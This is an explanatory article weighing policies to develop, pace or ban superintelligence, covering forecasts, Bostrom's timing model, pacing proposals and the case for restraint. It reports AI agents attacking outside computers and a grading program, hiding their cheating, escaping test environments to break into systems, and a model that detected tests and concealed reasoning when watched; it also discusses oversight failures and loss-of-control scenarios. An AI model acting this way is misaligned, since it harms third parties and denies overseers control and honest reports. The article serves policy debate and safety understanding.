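# Whether to develop or restrain superintelligence, and whether prohibiting a dangerous technology provokes its pursuit

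## Superintelligence and the choices about building it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but some large AI companies intend to. Governments, campaigners and the companies' own staff disagree about whether anyone should build it, how fast, and on what terms. Some want a legal ban. One objection to a ban is that forbidding a technology drives others to pursue it harder.

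No definition of superintelligence is generally accepted. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic paper on whether states could rationally agree to stop. They use the definition they consider least controversial, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", defines it in its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The differences are small, since both definitions require AI to outperform humans by a wide margin across a broad range of tasks.

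Today's AI beats specialists at particular jobs but is not broad enough to count as superintelligence. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits, some of which improved on published designs by a factor of ten or more. A model could do the same in a dozen other fields and still not be superintelligent, because the definition covers nearly everything that people do by thinking.

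Requiring a wide margin excludes AI that only matches or slightly exceeds human experts. Forecasters have separate names for these nearer milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their next milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which gives it the breadth of superintelligence without the margin. Even careful writers use these terms inconsistently. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies "superintelligence" to both milestones and "full superintelligence" to what lies beyond them. AI may move quickly from one milestone to the next, since AI that can replace AI researchers can work on its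 own successors (recursive self-improvement). But anyone drafting a ban still has to decide which milestones it covers.

### The official "super intelligence"

Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" to mean something much broader than superintelligence. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as US law already defines artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. This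 would include a program that recommends films. The order changes the name but not the scope of the law, according to the legal commentary in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

Some official statements that seem to be about superintelligence are therefore about AI in general. The US and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes as a dialogue on artificial intelligence. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "SI" should not be autonomous in major military actions, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he was referring to military AI of any kind. Officials write the general term as two words, so spelling is a rough guide to which meaning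 is intended, but it may become less reliable. The order also calls for a draft statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", and if Congress adopted one, a law against superintelligence and a law about "super intelligence" could use the terms with different meanings.

### How close it is

Forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them gave the first milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029. Neither milestone is superintelligence. For that, they cite a toy model by the researcher Tom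 Davidson in which it is about a year away, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain a runaway acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), also said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, however, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that people have begun to treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mother Jones found that most of the AI safety community still thinks the extreme risks are a few years away, and people outside it dispute many of its premises. The new forecasts also rely heavily on one report. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders have more reason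 to move their dates earlier than to settle on any particular year.

### Five policies

Proposed policies range from promoting development to banning it permanently. In practice, they differ in what a company could lawfully do the day after they took effect. Suppose a company sells access to a finished model, plans to train a stronger one, and is using its current model for research on that successor.

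Under a policy of speeding up development, the company may do all three and can expect the government to remove obstacles. US policy has leaned this way. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome rules. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration presented an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A government could go further and run the project itself. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists a "Manhattan project" to beat China as one plan.

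Ordinary regulation of superintelligence would set rules for how companies behave but wouldn't limit how capable their systems can become. A company could still sell and train models and automate its research after completing the required paperwork and satisfying inspectors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both parties in Congress have backed bills requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt a framework for managing risk. Licensing is among the stricter forms of regulation because a regulator can refuse a licence. OpenAI openly favoured it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

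Pacing means continuing development at a deliberately limited speed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of July that year, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. They were asking for the means to slow down, and left open when anyone should use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* then sketched four designs, and the company's next day looks different under each:

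- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it is to make the company spend all its compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) on serving customers. It could sell its finished model but not train the next one.
- Minimum shares of compute, for instance 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company has to publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The group's own modelling assumes that the safety work will advance capabilities by about as much again.
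- A limit on which models may do AI research. The company could train its stronger model, but for research it could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company. The example given is a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe, a level the group itself concedes is enormously high. A company below the ceiling could carry on as it liked.

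Companies have started to pace themselves. Business Standard reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks and announced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to improve its successors. It also reports that OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Neither company is legally bound to keep these measures. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he also asks in the same essay for compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. His proposals thus range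 from ordinary regulation to the most severe form of pacing. It is also unclear how much pacing the evidence justifies. The think tank IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds some preparation warranted but considers the size and dangers of the coming acceleration less well understood than the progress towards automation.

A conditional prohibition is a ban that lapses once stated conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, for example, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Under such a ban, an AI company could keep selling its current model and could train a stronger one that fell short of superintelligence. It could also do safety research, which might help meet the safety condition, but it could not try to build superintelligence. Legislators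 would find it hard to define when an attempt begins, because a training run can produce a more capable model than its developers expected. A cautious legislator would set the limit well below superintelligence, and the first activity to be banned would probably be the company's use of its current model to design the next.

A permanent ban forbids the same thing but has no condition for lifting it. The company would notice no difference on the first day, but in later years evidence of safety could not lift the ban without a new law. A company that expects a ban to lapse has some reason to keep its researchers together and wait, while one that expects it to last has more reason to disband them, move abroad or lobby for repeal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence.

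The scale ranks policies by what they ultimately rule out, not by how much work they stop immediately. A temporary pause on all frontier training would immediately halt more work than a permanent ban on superintelligence alone. Policies also differ in their defaults. Development continues under pacing unless a regulator tightens the limits, but stays stopped under a conditional prohibition until someone shows that the condition is met.

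### Restraining development and restraining the system

All five policies concern development, meaning whether and how soon anyone builds superintelligence. Other rules restrain the system itself, including how its makers design it, what it has access to and who can switch it off. The mandatory "kill switches" now under discussion in Congress are an example. A person can want strict controls on the system but oppose any limit on building it, or want a ban because they think such controls are hopeless. "Restraint" on its own means a deliberate limit on development, from slowing it to forbidding it.

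Some proposals would allow superintelligence to be developed but restrain it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", with safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold. They assume that someone will build superintelligence. The Business Times quotes them as reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, may be beyond control if it is vastly beyond understanding. If they are right, no design can keep a system under control above some level of capability, and the only way to prevent a loss of control is not to build it.

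Talk of "cultivating" superintelligence blurs the same distinction. It can mean promoting the technology, which belongs at the first point on the scale, or shaping it carefully as it develops. Someone who means the latter might favour ordinary regulation, pacing, or even a conditional prohibition while researchers work out the methods.

### The claim that a ban provokes pursuit

The provocation claim is that prohibiting a technology leads some actors to put more effort into it than they otherwise would. The strong form of the claim is that this extra effort outweighs whatever the prohibition prevents, so that total pursuit, or total danger, goes up.

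A similar but more familiar objection to a ban is that each state gains by carrying on while its rival stops. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This objection assumes only that China would continue as before, whereas provocation would mean that China did more because of the ban. Chinese state media and commentators come close to arguing provocation when they discuss US technology controls. According to Asia Times (2026), they expect further curbs only to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. But their argument is about a country that others cut off from supplies, and a ban on superintelligence might not cut anyone off.

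The claim that prohibition provokes pursuit matters because it is consistent with the main premise of the ban's supporters, that superintelligence would be dangerous. They can answer most objections by pointing to that danger, but this doesn't answer the strong form of the claim, that a ban would increase the pursuit of superintelligence. If that is true, the ban fails on its own terms, and does more harm the more dangerous superintelligence is.

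## The case for developing superintelligence

There are four arguments for building superintelligence: even a ban that everyone obeyed would deprive the world of whatever good superintelligence could do; somebody will build it anyway; more capable minds would be good in themselves, even if they displaced humans; and nobody can learn to make such systems safe without building them. People who make these arguments don't all favour speed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a prominent advocate of learning about safety by building, now wants the industry to slow down.

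### Delay costs lives

The argument from benefits runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence could cure most diseases, reverse ageing and help to avert other catastrophes.
2. Until it exists, people will go on dying of causes it could have prevented.
3. Building it soon puts fewer lives at risk than waiting would cost.

So someone should build it soon.

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so declining the surgery is dangerous too.

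His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be one in three.

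A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom's next model asks how long a wait is worthwhile. Everyone faces a constant yearly death rate, m₀ = 1/40, until the launch, and a much lower one, m₁ = 1/1,400, after a successful launch. A failed launch kills everyone at once. The probability of failure starts at p₀ and shrinks as safety work goes on, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r measures how fast safety improves. The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

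t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. Rearranging it gives a stopping rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Above that level, another month of safety work saves more expected life than the month's ordinary deaths take away. Some examples:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
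|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, the best time to launch superintelligence is latest when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch and very slow progress lowers it too little to justify waiting. When risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

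In Bostrom's fuller analysis, the optimal wait usually gets longer if people value later years less than earlier ones, or value each extra year of life a little less than the one before. It gets shorter if they expect life after the launch to be much better. The largest change comes from separating the time it takes to build a system from any pause before deploying it. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to study, with weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many scenarios the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If researchers can also test the system, they do better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

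The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If the model used that rate and risk fell by 10% a year, the launch threshold would drop from 19% to about 6%. A starting risk of 20% would then justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

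A simpler calculation also shows the trade-off. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths, while extinction would result in 8 billion. The delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore justify a one-year delay, but cutting it from 10% to 9.5% would not. The assumption favours speed, since no technology would prevent every death at once. If superintelligence prevented half of them, the delay would have to lower the risk by only about 0.375 percentage points.

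Counting future generations changes the result. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 100 million people are born each year for the next 10,000 years. Extinction would then prevent a trillion future lives as well as ending the 8 billion present ones. The delay still loses 60 million lives, because it doesn't stop anyone from being born. The break-even reduction in extinction risk falls to about 0.006 percentage points, or one chance in 17,000, and a longer future would make it smaller still. Almost any delay that made superintelligence safer would then be worthwhile.

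This is the most serious objection to the case for speed, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting stance, meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. It cites his 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be best if future people count. In a note opening the online version, he writes that he had planned to analyse the question with future people included but set that aside. He apparently also wrote, in a comment under the paper, that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He also leaves out the interests of digital minds. His models assume that a launch either succeeds or kills everyone, so they exclude futures in which people survive under AI they can't control.

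Defenders of speed can reply that people who are never born lose nothing, and that dying patients have a stronger claim than people who might exist in 10,000 years. They can also argue that a delay saves nobody unless someone uses it well. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, without assigning probabilities to them. For example, work could move to less scrupulous developers, or the campaign for a pause could intensify competition by drawing attention to the technology's strategic importance.

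It is also unclear how many of the benefits require superintelligence. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that today's models could already transform science and medicine, and that people could keep using them if governments stopped anything more powerful. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But treatments designed by superintelligence would need trials too, unless regulators changed the rules, yet in his models death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments.

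### Someone will build it anyway

The argument from inevitability is about what a careful developer should do in a crowded field:

1. Many companies and states could build superintelligence, and one developer's refusal would not stop the others.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how its builders go about it.
3. A careful developer at the front can make the outcome safer than it would otherwise be.

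So careful developers should build it, and should try to be first.

Anthropic's founders acted on a version of this argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a leading company can pull others into a "Race to the Top" on safety, for example through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He denies that this strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but accepts that it works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead accelerates the field.

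In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that a company racing towards superintelligence induces others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place. A careful company may therefore help create the competition it cites as its reason for competing. Competition also makes caution harder to keep up. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

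The usual reply is that a careful developer who stayed out would lose its influence and remove only one competitor. This is a good answer for a single company deciding alone, but a much weaker one against a law that binds every company, because it depends on competitors continuing to build, which the law would prohibit. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier and could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it.

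Amodei opposes a general halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states would develop superintelligence first, and partly because he values the benefits and believes people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. His answer would show whether he objects only because nobody could arrange such a pause, or whether his position depends on the benefits and his confidence about safety and has little to do with inevitability.

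### Successors to humanity

The succession view is more radical, because it treats the displacement of humans as acceptable or even desirable:

1. What makes a future good is how much its minds understand, experience and achieve, whatever those minds are made of.
2. Superintelligent minds could do far more of this than humans can.
3. A future that belonged to them could therefore be better than one that stayed human.

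So building superintelligence could be good even if it displaced us.

In *The Silent Consensus*, a personal essay on OpenAI's site, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, writes that he thinks many people in the industry expect humans to lose their primacy, though they mostly whisper it or leave it unsaid. Competition could bring this about without anyone intending it. If an AI-run company outperforms its rivals and its human managers only slow it down, the owners have a strong incentive to give up human control, and other companies have to follow. Ball said of those who hold this view, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

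Ball opposes succession from a position he calls "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that humans should keep control of civilisation because they built it, even if AI systems come to take part. The Salient's critic also wants humans to stay in charge, but finds this defence weak because it gives no account of virtue or value. A supporter of succession could add that founding an institution doesn't give anyone a permanent right to run it.

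A better objection is that a more capable system isn't necessarily a more valuable one, since it could outperform people at every cognitive task and yet experience nothing, or pursue goals worth nothing to anyone. Supporters can answer that we should build only successors that have whatever makes a mind valuable. But nobody knows how to check for that, so a developer who has to get it right has good reason to go slowly.

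The succession view also fits badly with Bostrom's case for speed. His 97% comes from counting only people who already exist, and they are the people who might be sacrificed to succession. Anyone who gives weight to minds that don't yet exist has to include future humans and better-designed successors, and the loss from a year's delay is tiny compared with their interests.

### Learning by building

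The last argument is about how researchers find out what is safe:

1. Making superintelligence safe requires knowing how very capable systems behave and fail.
2. Researchers can't get this knowledge from theory, or from much weaker systems.
3. A halt to building would therefore halt the learning as well.

So developers should keep building, and use what they learn from each system to make the next one safe.

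In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom's safety windfall is based on the same idea, since it begins only when researchers have the real system.

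The danger is that they might build a system they can't study safely. Two of the main ways of checking a model, watching how it behaves in tests and reading its written reasoning, have become less reliable. Rodriguez reports that when outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra model, it detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Mowshowitz says Amodei's second essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he believes it would notice in time if it couldn't.

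Amodei answers that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But if researchers have so much left to learn from existing models, they can continue for some time without a stronger one. The argument therefore supports building in steps, with enough time to study the result of each, more than building as fast as possible.

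### The pacing proposals of 2026

Advocates of pacing accept much of the case for development but reject its urgency. Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on September 12, gave two reasons for it. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside computers, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to break into the program grading the agents. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

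He proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree on limits, and that his plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said any slowdown must not let China overtake the US, and he would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

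The second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, impose a waiting period before a new model may work on its successors, and limit capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei prefers limiting capabilities to capping compute. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and he suggests no figures. He describes Anthropic's own measures, such as delaying its next model, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He still considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

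Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, quickly endorsed the September essay, but they had different things in mind. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," Altman wrote, as quoted by Asianet Newsable. He expected progress to stay rapid but slower than it could be, because safety checks and monitoring take resources. His conditions were looser than Amodei's. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators and welcomed a federal framework, but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

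Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The proposals also drew criticism from people who wanted less restraint and others who wanted more. President Trump rejected any significant slowdown. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development but worries that fear of AI self-improvement will lead to policies that block medical progress and ignore the harm to economic growth. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according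 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Whether pacing serves the companies

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving, because "competition is coming up fast" and a slowdown benefits the companies already ahead. He also said talk of danger could be useful "hype & puffery" before the companies sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that costly rules will keep newcomers out. It also questions the independence of METR, an evaluator that Amodei favours. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine, some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Musk has an interest too, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity, according to International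 Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

Parts of the proposal would disadvantage Anthropic. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he describes the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model as "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He would also apply the law only to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. This exemption would help smaller companies less than it seems to, because a newcomer would face the full rules just as it became a serious competitor. The antitrust waiver is also suspect, since it would let rivals agree to compete less.

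Still, a selfish motive doesn't make the danger less real. The charge matters mainly for deciding who should set the limits. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace when his company is winning. A regulator independent of the companies would partly answer this objection. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries about the regulator too, since Amodei's essay doesn't explain who would control the officials who could shut AI down.

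### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever let superintelligence make decisions for them. Mills reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. Once a machine has been shown to prevent more deaths than any person could, more people die if humans insist on using their own judgement.

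Rivals had already begun to attack this idea. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." On another occasion, he called losing all control in exchange for a cancer cure "a terrible sales pitch", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Musk repeated his old prediction, though not as a recommendation, that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors".

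Amodei responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* carries the full post, in which he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing society from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He described his view on automating tasks as mixed and no different from that of other companies. He accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He defended an earlier comment about autonomous weapons but did not mention the February remark.

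Wang, Altman and Amodei therefore all say that AI should not govern, but which decisions count as governing remains in dispute. Amodei's distinction works well for driving a car but less well for a possibility he raised in a 2024 essay, in which superintelligent systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps guided by human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. Even if AI only performed tasks, people could lose control, because companies could automate one task after another, as Ball describes, without anyone voting for the result.

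Amodei names one task he would not fully hand over to Claude: building successive frontier models. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect this to be safe without meaningful human supervision. The Straits Times notes that he did not say where the limit should be, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September.

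## The case for restraining superintelligence

The main argument for restraint is that people could lose control of superintelligence and never regain it. Its starkest version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Many supporters of a ban are less sure of disaster than that title suggests, and the argument doesn't need certainty:

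1. Developers could reach superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system.
3. An uncontrolled one could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, including human extinction.
4. It is better to wait for a way to control it than to take that risk.

One argument for restraining superintelligence is that nobody should build it until someone knows how to control it. Another is that companies have no right to build it without the public's agreement, however safe they think it is.

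### Whether today's methods are enough

Progress so far has come from more computing power and better algorithms, and companies are still adding both. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI point out that in five years AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They expect a few more years at that pace could take AI well past human level in nearly every domain. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new Astra model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). A company president's remark on launch day is weaker evidence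 than the independent forecasts that shortened in November, though those also rest on little data.

A sceptic can reply that AI might match human experts without greatly exceeding them. Progress with present methods might slow near the level of the best humans, especially in work where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right. If so, a ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice nothing, because it would forbid something nobody could do. The loss would come from the less powerful systems that a workable ban also has to forbid.

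The premise also matters for enforcement. Today's methods need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. If superintelligence instead required a new method that ran on ordinary computers, it might be further off, but a ban would be much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues accept that their own plan would not work if such a method were discovered.

### Whether anyone could control it

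Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They don't write its behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues argue that developers therefore can't set a model's goals directly, or say with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training. They add that developers haven't solved even much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers try to block, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks.

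Incidents in 2026 further supported this premise. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from external testers' environments and broke into three organisations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

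Human error explains how some of these models got out, but it doesn't explain what they did next. The OpenAI agents' messages also make it hard to argue that they had misunderstood their instructions. Still, they were trying to get the answers to a task that people had set, there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake, and people discovered what they had done. To conclude from these incidents that people could permanently lose control, one has to assume that a far more capable system would behave similarly and that nobody could catch or stop it.

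Critics of a ban see the incidents as a security problem. Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that governments should enforce existing laws against hacking and fraud, and give businesses the latest tools to defend themselves. These measures are sensible for AI that people can switch off, but less useful against superintelligence, because a law can punish a company only if the company and the courts are still in charge afterwards.

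A better answer is that AI could do the missing research. Developers might build systems roughly as capable as human experts, have them work on control, and then use the results when building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. The plan would also work only if those systems either shared their developers' aims or did useful, honest work without sharing them, and developers would have to be confident which was true.

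People would then have to judge research they could not have done themselves. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) question any plan that relies on AI to make AI safe unless it also gives human decision-makers the understanding they need. They propose requiring whoever approves a system to show they can explain the case for its safety, use that case to make predictions, and challenge it. They tried their method on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as an example of extreme uncertainty. They write that support in such cases may have to come from theory, since there is no system to measure.

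Nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so neither campaigners nor developers can prove their claims about whether it would escape control. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. In aviation and nuclear power, the builder has to show that a design is safe, and under that rule uncertainty is a reason not to proceed. Critics of a ban usually prefer the rule that applies to most new products, under which a government has to show harm before it intervenes.

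### Whether a failure would be final

Scher and colleagues write that uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone deliberately, for example to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. They think other dangers of AI, such as engineered diseases, wars and mass unemployment, would be terrible but probably survivable. But people would have no second chance after losing control to something more capable than humanity.

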